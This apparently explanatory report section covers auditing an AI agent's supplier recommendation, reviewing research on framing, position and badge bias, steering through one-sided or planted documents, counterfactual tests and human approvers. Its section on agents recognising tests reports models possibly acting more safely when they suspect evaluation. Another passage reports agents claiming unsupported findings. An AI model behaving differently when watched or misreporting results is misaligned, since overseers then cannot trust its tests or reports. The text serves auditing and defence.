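*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) tested this kind of wording on serious decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. One of its 240 scenarios asks whether to invest $8,000 in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a good outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of not getting one. Each scenario also has a neutral version, and all three versions appear at four levels of probability, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered each prompt with "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

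The table compares the gain and loss answers in 6,644 groups, each consisting of one scenario at one probability, answered by one model.

| Change from gain to loss wording | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4,491 | 67.6% |
| "Uncertain" to "no" | 1,301 | 19.6% |
| "Yes" to "uncertain" | 681 | 10.2% |
| Other changes into or out of "uncertain" | 129 | 1.9% |
| Direct reversal between "yes" and "no" | 42 | 0.63% |

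The advice changed in 32.4% of groups but reversed in only 0.63%, so an auditor who looked only for reversals would underestimate the effect of wording. Smaller changes can also matter. A move from "uncertain" to "no" could drop a supplier from the shortlist, and a move from "yes" to "uncertain" lets an employee decide according to their own preference. Loss wording made the advice more negative in at least 92% of the groups that changed.

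The share of groups in which a model changed its advice ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice in 22.8% of groups and never reversed it. Chance variation explains only a small part of these changes. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating the same prompt changed the answer 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% when the wording switched between gain and loss.

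These rates may not apply to Alder's 98%, because the researchers tested only probabilities from 20 to 80%. Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings, on a five-point scale, by 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% but by only 0.11 when it was 80%. The researchers also asked about one action at a time, whereas the finance director is comparing suppliers.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, one with the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They then raised the price of the first product until the model chose it only half the time. For headphones, the premium at that point was about 22% for GPT-4o, 8% for Claude Sonnet, 2% for GPT-4o mini and zero for Llama-3.3-70B. If GPT-4o treated a €20,000 payroll contract the same way, the better-sounding sentence would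 be worth over €4,000. Not every change of wording matters, however, as changing a percentage into a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o.

### Whether further reading removes the effect

An agent usually reads more than one sentence about each option, and the extra information might weaken the effect of the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested this in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, using four problems similar to Tversky and Kahneman's, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of cards on subjects such as cost, timing and reliability. The table shows how much more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording, in percentage points.

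| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Adding two cards narrowed the gap in every model, but adding more did not always narrow it further. GPT-4o-mini ended with a wider gap than it had with no cards. Among the results with cards, the gap was reliably within 10 points only for GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two.

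Even the improvement is hard to interpret, because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. Under gain wording, the models with cards already chose the safe option at least 96% of the time. Anything that pushed them towards the safe option under loss wording would narrow the gap, even if they were just as sensitive to wording. The models also answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them, which may explain some of the change. An auditor therefore can't assume that a long report will correct for a slanted summary at the top.

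For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all the gap that remained with cards came from the famous outbreak problem, in the version where 400 people die. The models may have recognised it from their training data. The two versions may also differ slightly in meaning, since one states the deaths and the other leaves the reader to work them out.

### Whether reasoning models resist framing

Chandramouli and Gernand had their models answer without reasoning first. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models, some of them trained to reason. Gain or loss framing and the order of the options barely affected reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were highly sensitive to both, and more sensitive to framing than the 360 people who took the same test.

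Yet in the experiment by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, two reasoning models did no better than average. GPT-5 changed its advice in 33.4% of groups and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 32.6%.

The difference in task probably explains much of this. In the gambles that Ge and colleagues used, "loss" means actually losing money. One pair offers an 80% chance of winning $5,000 or a certain $3,500, and the loss version turns both amounts into losses. The gamble is worth $4,000 on average, so it is the better choice when the money is a gain and the worse one when it is a loss. A model that calculates averages should therefore switch. Ge and colleagues measure consistency as

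$$1 - \text{average of } \left|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\right|$$

where *p*<sub>gain</sub> and *p*<sub>loss</sub> are the shares of runs in which the model picks a given option, such as the gamble. A model that always takes this gamble as a gain and never as a loss scores 1. That is good evidence that it can calculate, but it doesn't show that the model would treat "98% on time" and "2% late" alike. The startup question can't be settled by calculation, because it doesn't say how much the investment might earn or lose.

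The measures also differ. Ge and colleagues made models choose between two options, while Zhang, Cui and colleagues also allowed "uncertain". Counting only reversals, GPT-5 changed in 1.5% of groups and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.2%. Both rates might have been higher if the models had been forced to choose, since some "uncertain" answers could have become reversals.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) shows more clearly how much the measure matters. It tested Jev, a model that returns a choice together with a probability for each option. In one problem, Jev made the same choice in all 1,000 runs, but loss wording lowered the probability it gave the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points. An auditor who saved only the final choices would have missed this. If an agent scores suppliers, the auditor should save the scores as well as the winner.

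Differences in settings are a weaker explanation. Zhang, Cui and colleagues limited most answers, including those from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 1,500 tokens and minimized random variation. Ge and colleagues allowed more variation and only 1,024 tokens. Neither team reported the reasoning effort it set, so settings may still have played a part.

*An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested models on realistic scenarios, such as a business merger, and also found no systematic difference between reasoning models, such as o3, and the others.

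These results suggest that reasoning protects an agent much more when it can calculate the best answer than when it has to make a judgement. For example, a payroll agent can calculate which supplier is cheapest, but not whether a 2% late rate is acceptable. The benefits of more reasoning followed a similar pattern when users objected to a model's answer. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to give the same models both kinds of task, with reasoning switched on and off.

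Ranking models by their resistance to framing is also unreliable. In the main experiment by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But when they rewrote some of their prompts in a conversational style, Claude changed its advice in 32.0% of cases and Gemini in 14.1%. The rewritten prompts covered just 32 scenarios, so part of the difference could come from the choice of scenarios.

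### Position, labels and badges

The layout of a page can affect a choice even when every word stays the same. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 pages with random positions and labels and small random changes to prices, ratings and review counts. Because the labels were random, they gave no information about the products.

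The table shows the effect of a label on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Label | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but the columns they chose from most differed. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position still affected their choices when they received a plain text list instead of a page with pictures.

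These models are now out of date, and the favoured position can change with an update. One update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched the favoured position from the bottom row to the top. An auditor therefore can't rely on a single measurement of a model's position bias to correct for it.

Later tests found similar effects in newer models. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had models choose between two software tools listed in a directory. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool listed first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second tool, choosing the first only 21% of the time. A "Sponsored" label again counted against a tool, reducing choices of a heavily promoted one by 26 to 34 points in four of the five models tested.

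By contrast, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested showed little position bias when choosing independently, and that people showed more. The size of the effect may depend on how much the options differ in other ways. In Wang's tests, order made no difference to GPT-5.4-nano when one tool didn't cover the region or language the user needed. Buecheler and colleagues found that when two products were otherwise identical, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price among models whose choices depended on price. Position is therefore most likely to decide the result when the suppliers are closely matched.

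Position seemed to matter much more in the mock shop than in the choice between two identical products. In the shop, moving a product up a row made up for roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. One likely reason is that the eight products in the shop also differed in brand, rating and description, while the two identical products differed only in price.

A badge can be useful evidence for an agent if an independent body awarded it after a proper test. If Cedar's page displays a "Top Payroll Provider" badge, the auditor should find out who awarded it, what they tested and whether Cedar paid for it. If nobody can answer, the firm should remove the badge from the material before the agent reads it.

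### Restating every probability in the same way

The most effective remedy in the experiments by Zhang, Cui and colleagues was to restate each probability in a standard sentence before the model gave advice. The sentence gives both sides, such as a 60% chance of a good outcome and a 40% chance of not getting one. This reduced the rate of changed advice from 34.2% to 6.7%. Instructing the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced it only to 22.8%.

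The remedy works so well because it turns the gain and loss versions into the same text. The remaining 6.7% is about what repeated runs of one prompt would produce. So the experiment shows that standardising removes the difference between the two wordings, but not that it improves the advice. The standard sentence also puts the good outcome first, which could make every supplier sound slightly better. This matters more when deciding whether to buy at all than when comparing suppliers, because a comparison treats them all the same way.

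The next table applies the method to claims that payroll suppliers might make.

| Supplier's claim | What the agent should receive |
|---|---|
| "98% of payrolls on time" | 98% of payrolls on time, 2% late |
| "2% of payrolls late" | 98% of payrolls on time, 2% late |
| "Half as many late payrolls as last year" | The rate for each year, or "rate not given" |
| "World-class reliability" | "Rate not given" |

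The first two claims become identical, as they should. The third might describe a fall from 4% to 2% or from 20% to 10%, so someone has to ask the supplier for the figures. The fourth contains no probability to restate.

The standard form should also keep the unit. A 2% rate of late payrolls means one late payroll in 50, which is about one a year for a firm that pays weekly and one every four years for a firm that pays monthly. It isn't the same as paying 2% of employees late, because one late payroll may delay everyone's wages. The suppliers also need to define "late" the same way. If Alder counts any payment after 9 a.m. as late and Cedar counts only those that arrive the next day, the same percentage would reflect different performance.

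Ordinary software or a separate session of the agent can do the rewriting, so the session giving the advice never sees the original wording. The firm should keep the originals, because a mistake in the rewriting could change the recommendation. Someone can check the few figures that matter most against the suppliers' documents.

### Framings that standard probabilities can't reach

Wang added empty compliments to one tool's description, such as calling it "world-class". Combining four kinds of praise raised the tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in both GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. With praise, GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool whose capacity was too small for the task in 51% of trials, up from 16% without it. This would be like recommending a "world-class" payroll system that handles 200 employees to a firm that has 250. But praise never led either model to choose a tool that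 lacked the region or language the user needed.

Listing each tool's limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Most of this gain came from weakening the effect of praise, since the model was already right 84% of the time when it read ordinary prose without praise. A warning that some providers were commercial partners affected only one of five models. Wang tested the separate fields on two small models, so a stronger agent may need them less.

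The firm can use the same approach by putting the items it requires from every supplier into a table, with one row per supplier and columns such as five-year cost, late payrolls and maximum number of employees. It should shuffle the rows between runs, as with any list of suppliers. The entries can still be wrong if the person or supplier filling them in gives inaccurate information. Fixed columns can also leave out something important, as a fixed rule for choosing sources can, so the table needs a column for other verified facts.

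A rule that contains no probability can also be worded in different ways. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a voting puzzle in which everyone who picks option A survives, and those who pick B survive only if enough others also pick B. One version stressed the voter's own survival and the other stressed everyone's. The models picked B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The puzzle is far from a business decision, but suppliers can also word contract rules in more than one way. "We refund the monthly fee if payroll is late" and "You pay only for months when payroll is on time" can describe the same terms. The auditor can replace either wording with a short list of what the firm pays in each case.

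A standard form also doesn't make up for a missing comparison. Alder's "98% on time, 2% late" sounds good on its own, but if Birch and Cedar both managed 99.9% on time, Alder would be the worst choice on punctuality. Its late rate would be 20 times theirs, even though the on-time rates differ by less than two percentage points. The table should show the late rate for every supplier.

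## Testing whether a recommendation was steered

Finding a one-sided file or a flattering sentence in the agent's context doesn't prove that it changed the recommendation, since Cedar might have won anyway. To find out, the auditor can use a counterfactual test, which means running the agent again with one input changed and everything else fixed. The test has five steps:

1. Save the exact inputs and the model version.
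2. Repeat the run unchanged, to measure how much the answer varies by chance.
3. Change one input at a time.
4. Compare the effect of each change with the chance variation.
5. Inspect whichever input moved the recommendation.

### Saving the run

The auditor needs everything the model received, in the order it arrived: the standing instructions, the question, the memory notes, the tool descriptions, the search results and the text of each page. This includes small details such as the date. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports that a model gave identical outputs across several runs while the date in its system prompt stayed the same. An auditor who reruns a question a week later may therefore change an input without noticing.

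*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a free software package for this kind of test. TRACE records the complete context before each call to the model, every tool call, and how each memory note entered the context. Each run starts in an empty workspace, and TRACE stops the agent from loading other files on the auditor's computer. Otherwise, the auditor's own notes about Cedar could end up in the test.

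The saved log also needs to link each source label to a document. If the agent's write-up cites "source 3" and nobody recorded which document that was, the citation is useless as evidence, and a language model asked to review the log may obscure the missing link with unsupported claims. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Claude Sonnet model correctly answered all 64 control questions about saved logs. In 28 other cases, the researchers withheld the list it needed to match labels to records, and the model made 26 unsupported assertions.

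Recording the model's name may not be enough, because a developer can change the model behind a name. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, had this problem with two OpenAI models available only under undated names, and so repeated the unchanged runs alongside the altered ones instead of relying on the earlier results. An auditor should do the same, mixing the two kinds of run in random order. If the developer has retired the model that recommended Cedar, the auditor can only test its replacement.

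Giving every run the same saved search results removes one source of variation from the comparison. In *TaxoBench* (2026), a test of research agents, scores barely varied between runs when the inputs were fixed, and varied more when the agents did their own searches. But runs that reuse saved results can't reveal a problem with the searches themselves, so if the auditor suspects the search terms, some runs need to search again.

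### Measuring ordinary variation

An agent's recommendation can change even when its inputs stay the same. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes a study in which volunteers ran 2,961 prompts asking AI products to recommend brands. ChatGPT and Google's AI search had less than a 1 in 100 chance of giving the same list twice. A whole list is much less likely to repeat than a single top choice, so this figure overstates how often an agent would change which supplier it recommends.

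In Liu's experiment, agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra analysed simulated financial data and decided whether they could forecast returns better than a simple average. Two runs with identical data and instructions disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should in theory make its choices repeatable, doesn't solve this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that results still varied at that setting.

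If there are two possible answers and the agent gives one of them with probability *p*, two runs disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

An agent that picks Cedar 96% of the time will give different answers in about 8% of pairs, and one that picks Cedar 70% of the time will do so in 42%. The second agent has difficulty choosing between the suppliers, and the finance director should know that even if nobody has interfered.

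### Changing one input at a time

The next table lists changes an auditor could make to the payroll question.

| Input | Changed version | What to inspect if the answer moves |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Documents that favour a different supplier | Who chose the documents, and from what |
| Wording | The same facts in a standard form | The supplier's original claims |
| Order | The same documents, shuffled | The search ranking or the layout of the file |
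| Memory | One note removed, or swapped for an irrelevant one | Who or what wrote the note |
| Division of the task | All criteria and suppliers in one question | Who wrote the sub-questions and the combining rule |

A test can easily change more of an agent's input than intended. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) guarded against this in *CITECHOICE* when they replayed saved searches by an agent based on GPT-5.4. They changed the order or the format of a document and had the agent write its answer again. Before each replay, a program compared the edited record with the original and stopped if it found any other change.

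Selvam and Ghosh's results also show why an auditor needs to run an experiment rather than look for patterns in old logs. The agent cited 85% of the documents that appeared first in the search results and 43% of those in fifth place, but that gap may partly reflect quality, since search engines tend to put better pages first. When the researchers swapped two documents that supported the same fact, the higher position raised the citation rate by only 7.9 percentage points, and in a second set of searches it didn't raise it at all. Chance also played a large part in the experiment, since 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a document changed when the agent answered again from an identical record.

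An irrelevant change makes a useful control. Hagar gave six current models questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with fixed search results and a one- or two-sentence note about the user. A note that the user keeps a houseplant had no detectable effect on the sources the models cited. A note that the user likes a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources, so the note's content mattered, not just its presence.

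The firm should test the model it uses, because an average over several models can hide large differences between them. Another of Hagar's notes described a user who distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election. With that note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited one.

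The auditor should test the employee's wording of the question separately. Liu added one sentence to the instructions and measured how often Opus concluded that it could forecast returns. It did so in 61% of datasets when Liu told it that earlier research had found a real signal in such data, 46% when Liu added nothing, and 32% when Liu told it that finding a signal was very unlikely. A sentence such as "Cedar did well in last year's review" in the employee's question may have a similar effect, so the auditor should try the question without it.

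The auditor should compare final recommendations as well as search logs. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one fact about the user and kept the rest of the context fixed. The agents investigated broadly similar questions, but their recommendations differed more clearly than their search requests.

### The counterfactual evidence audit

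The counterfactual evidence audit, which Usman set out in the October 2026 version of the study mentioned earlier, is the most developed test of an agent's evidence. It measures how much a decision depends on which side's documents the agent reads.

The agent makes six decisions about office and remote work, such as where to hire and how to judge performance. Each has three options, ranging from office-centred to remote-centred. The agent makes all six decisions twice, once after reading documents that favour the office and once after reading documents that favour remote work. The two sets of documents are mirrored, so an argument that offices help colleagues work together has a counterpart about the benefits of working from home.

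If the options score 0, 1 and 2 from office to remote, the agent's susceptibility is

$$S = \bar{y}_{\text{office}} - \bar{y}_{\text{remote}}$$

where each *ȳ* is the average score after reading that side's documents. A value of −1 means that switching sides moved the decision by one option, in the direction the documents favoured. Zero means no average difference, and a positive value means that the agent moved away from what it had read.

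Testing both directions matters because evidence for the option an agent already prefers has no visible effect. In an earlier version of *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults*, a small model, Llama 3.2-3B, recommended remote work in all 20 runs after reading ordinary posts. Posts favouring the office reduced this to 10, while posts favouring remote work left it at 20, so a test that used only the latter would have found no effect.

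The audit measures *S* after the agent reads five documents and uses that value to predict *S* after 45. This can work if an agent that follows a few one-sided documents on a question also tends to follow many. Usman tested the prediction on three held-out models, LFM2.5, Granite 4 and Apertus, which gave 18 pairs of model and decision. The table shows four of these pairs.

| Model and decision | *S* with 5 documents | *S* with 45 documents |
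|---|---|---|
| Granite 4, team design | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Apertus, office investment | −0.65 | −0.85 |
| Apertus, judging performance | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| LFM2.5, office investment | 0.20 | −0.30 |

Across all 18 pairs, the two measurements had a rank correlation of 0.855, where 1 would mean they put the pairs in the same order. The prediction was off by 0.17 on average.

The audit also had a precision of 1.00, meaning that every pair it flagged as susceptible was susceptible with 45 documents. Its sensitivity, the share of susceptible pairs it flagged, was 0.69. A cutoff of 0.20 in either direction reproduces both figures. With that cutoff, 13 of the 18 pairs were susceptible, and the audit flagged nine of them and missed four. Passing the audit therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe. The perfect precision rests on only nine pairs, and in one of them, LFM2.5 on office investment, the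 audit predicted a move in the wrong direction.

The prediction failed for OpenAI's three Codex agents, whose recommendations shifted with five documents but not significantly with the full set. For the version called Luna, effects were 0.65 to 0.75 in size in the short audit and 0.05 to 0.40 with the full set. Auditors should therefore test strong agents on a full-length file. The full set may still have had some effect, since three of the 18 intervals (one per combination of agent and decision) excluded zero before Usman corrected for the number of tests.

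Order alone had no significant effect, and warning the agent that an untrusted ranking system might have overrepresented one side didn't reliably help. Across seven open-weight models, the warning reduced susceptibility by 0.175 in OLMo 3 and changed it by at most 0.042 in either direction in the other six.

These results undercut two claims in the earlier version. It presented a warning as a partial defence because adding one brought Llama 3.2-3B's remote-work recommendations back up from 10 out of 20 to 17. It also described the ranking system as the means of control, although its experiments changed both which posts the agent read and their order. The October results support the narrower claim that the choice of documents can steer some agents.

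Even that claim rests on one topic and on arguments written for the experiment. Reasonable people disagree about office work, whereas a payroll decision also involves prices and error rates that the agent can check. A firm can copy Usman's method, but the cutoff and the correlation may not carry over.

Balanced documents don't provide a neutral reference point either. When the seven models read a balanced set, their decisions moved by an average of 0.12 to 0.48 from the ones they made with no documents. The auditor should therefore compare the two one-sided versions rather than treat the balanced answer as correct.

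### A worked example

Suppose the payroll decision has come down to Cedar or Birch. The auditor prepares two dossiers, one favouring Cedar and the other Birch, with the same number of documents, on the same subjects and of similar quality. The agent answers the question 40 times with each dossier, which makes 40 pairs of runs. The auditor also makes 40 pairs in which the agent reads the original documents both times.

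| | Recommendation changed | Recommendation stayed the same | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored dossiers | 14 | 26 | 35% |
| Unchanged reruns | 3 | 37 | 7.5% |

The difference is 27.5 percentage points. If the two sets of runs are independent, an approximate 95% interval is

$$0.275 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{40} + \frac{0.075 \times 0.925}{40}}$$

or about 11 to 44 points. Chance variation is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the choice of documents probably affected the answer. The size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

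With ten pairs of each kind, the auditor might have seen four changes in one kind and one in the other. That 30-point difference is slightly larger than before, but the interval would run from about −6 to 66, which includes zero. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that follows the same rule. On a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36.

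The formula would be wrong if the auditor had used the same runs in both rows, or had put each of 40 different supplier questions through both tests, because the results would be related. The auditor would then need a method for matched data.

The direction of the changes provides further evidence. Suppose the agent recommended whichever supplier the dossier favoured in 13 of the 14 changed pairs, and did the opposite both times in the other pair. If the changes were random, a split this uneven would occur about once in 550 tests. Subtracting 1 from 13 and dividing by 40 gives 0.30, the size of Usman's measure for a choice between two options. Random changes tend to cancel out in this figure because they go both ways.

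If an auditor runs independent tests on all five inputs in the first table at the usual 5% level, and all five are harmless, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a 1% level for each test lowers this chance to about 5%.

The auditor should write down these rules before the runs start and leave the calculation to ordinary software. Handing the judgement to another agent is risky. When Liu's simulated data contained no signal, the agents still reported a successful forecast in 16 to 44% of datasets. Telling the agents to apply a 5% significance level cut this to 0 to 3% for the three commercial agents, but they also missed more real signals. Opus's detection rate for the strongest signal fell from 74% to 45%.

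### Tracing the change to a source

Once the auditor knows that the evidence changed the recommendation, they can look for the document responsible. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a method that works on a saved run. It masks a suspected passage, leaves the surrounding text in place and has the model answer again. If the suspicious answer disappears, that passage was probably responsible. The firm could then remove one planted sentence from a forum thread and keep the customers' complaints around it.

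Cui and Liu tested this method on factual questions with planted text and excluded cases where someone has tampered with the model itself. The method also works only on text that the agent read. If the employee left out two critical reports on Cedar, there is nothing to mask, and the auditor has to add the reports and ask the question again.

Removing one document at a time can fail to show what influenced a recommendation when two documents contain the same claim. Suppose people in two forum threads claim that Birch loses customers' data, and the agent rejects Birch if it reads either thread. Removing only one thread doesn't change the result, so neither appears to matter, even though together they caused the rejection.

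ContextCite, an earlier method that *Tokengeist* (2026) builds on, removes different combinations of sources instead. It then fits a simple formula,

$$\text{score} \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and *w<sub>i</sub>* measures how much that source supports the answer. The score comes from the probability that the model gives to its original answer. An auditor who can't see that probability could use the share of runs that recommend Cedar. In the forum example, both threads would get a positive weight, because some of the combinations leave out both. *Tokengeist* extends the tracing over several turns, which helps when the write-up relies on a sub-agent's summary and the summary relies on a web page.

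Other tools trace sources without rerunning anything. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a system that runs beside the agent and links each sentence the agent writes to the documents, memory notes or instructions that seem to support it. This quickly identifies sources that may have influenced the recommendation, but a sentence can resemble a document that had no effect on the decision, so the auditor still needs to remove the document and rerun the question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) adds that the right source depends on what the auditor wants to know. For example, the document that supplied Cedar's price may not explain why the agent dropped Alder.

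If the agent did its own searching, the auditor may want to know whether the search slanted the evidence. Xiao and colleagues prove that their statistical correction, which estimates what the whole collection of documents supports, can't detect this. Two searches of Cedar's ten reviews should give the same corrected estimate even if one was badly one-sided, because the correction removes the difference the auditor is looking for. The auditor can find the search's effect only by changing the search and running it again.

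Some of those effects are easier to measure than others. Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 searches, varying how the agent chose documents and when it stopped. On a scale where 1 means perfectly repeatable, the effect of choosing documents scored about 0.68 and the effect of stopping about 0.10. An auditor would therefore need many more runs to learn whether an agent stopped reading too soon.

### When a changed answer is a good sign

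An agent that is sensitive to its inputs has not necessarily been manipulated, since advice should change when the relevant evidence does. In the worked example, a sensible adviser might recommend Cedar after reading a strong case for Cedar, and Birch after reading an equally strong case for Birch. The result shows that whoever chose the documents could have decided the outcome, but not that anyone did so on purpose.

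Changing the order, using equivalent wording or editing an irrelevant memory note adds no information about the suppliers. If one of these changes shifts the recommendation more than chance would, the agent has made a mistake, whether or not anyone exploited it.

An agent may also pass the test because training has taught its model to favour Cedar, so that it recommends Cedar after reading either dossier. Rerunning the question can't remove the effect of training, because every run uses the same model. The auditor can compare versions from before and after an update, or give the same dossiers to another company's model. If that model chooses Birch, the disagreement doesn't show which model is right, but it is a good reason to have a person compare the suppliers.

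### Agents that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the agent behaves as it does in real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked, but models may not consider whether they are being tested during ordinary work.

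Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous runs. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because some scenarios may be both easier to recognise as tests and easier to handle safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

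An agent can recognize a test without mentioning it, which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) treats as a problem in its own right, so searching the agent's reasoning for the word "test" won't settle whether it has. Replaying a real payroll question with its original files, in the firm's usual system, should give the agent fewer clues than an invented exercise. The mirrored dossiers are most likely to reveal the test, so the auditor should build them from genuine documents where possible and avoid file names such as "pro-Cedar version".

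## Setting permissions and deciding whether to approve

Most recommendations will never go through a counterfactual test. The last check is usually one person who reads the write-up and signs it, and experiments suggest that this person will often miss a manipulation. A firm can improve the chance of catching one by not letting any one person control the whole process, from asking the question to signing the recommendation, and by showing the approver how the agent reached it.

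### What an approver can catch

In *The Illusion of Choice*, a workshop paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI agents decisions with known right answers. Both relied on a system that retrieved documents and used them to answer questions. In the manipulated version, the researchers planted misleading sources and told the system to reframe the evidence it found.

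| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in accuracy | 50 points | 28 points |
| Corrected their first decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |
| Saw manipulation where there was none | 30% | 48% |

Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation. If one recommendation in ten is steered and approvers do as well as these participants, then out of 100 recommendations they would suspect six of the ten steered ones and 27 of the 90 that weren't steered. Fewer than one in five of their suspicions would be right. An approver's suspicion therefore justifies checking the evidence but not rejecting a supplier.

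The falls in accuracy are the largest Choi and colleagues found, not averages, and they come from two manipulations used together. An employee who can only attach documents would probably have less effect. The results suggest using the agents to reconsider a decision once somebody has found the missing evidence. They would be poor judges of whether anyone had manipulated the decision, since they raised false alarms almost half the time.

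In MIT Media Lab's ABxLab shopping experiments, people resisted manipulation better than agents did, so it isn't clear that agents have the advantage. The result may depend on the task, because a person can ignore a "bestseller" badge but has little else to judge by when the evidence itself is misleading.

Noticing an attempt to persuade doesn't always help. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI tailored its arguments to each participant without inventing any evidence. Participants noticed the attempt to persuade them, but their rankings still moved and they didn't rate the AI any lower. But in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), explicitly disclosing an agent's manipulative tactics significantly reduced the shift in people's beliefs. An auditor who finds a slanted source should therefore name the problem in the record. Correcting the evidence and running the question again is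 even better, because the approver then doesn't have to allow for the slant.

### When the agent has a job title

Approvers may also check less carefully when their firm treats an agent as a colleague. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. They told some managers that an AI tool had produced the documents, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had produced them, and the rest that they were the work of a human employee called Alex.

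Overall, the label made no significant difference, but it did among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts. In the initial survey, 23% of managers reported that their firms do this.

| Managers at firms that list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | About 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | About 72% |
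| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | About 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | About 27% |

The score, which combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of flagged passages that were really errors, fell by about 16%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* gives a better-known figure, 18% fewer errors identified, but doesn't mention that the effect appeared only in this group.

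The managers' firms had decided for themselves whether to list agents, so some other feature of those firms could be responsible. Wiles and colleagues checked firm size, industry and managers' own use of AI, and none of these factors reproduced the pattern. The draft is preliminary, and the managers were proofreading a budget, which is a different task from judging a supplier.

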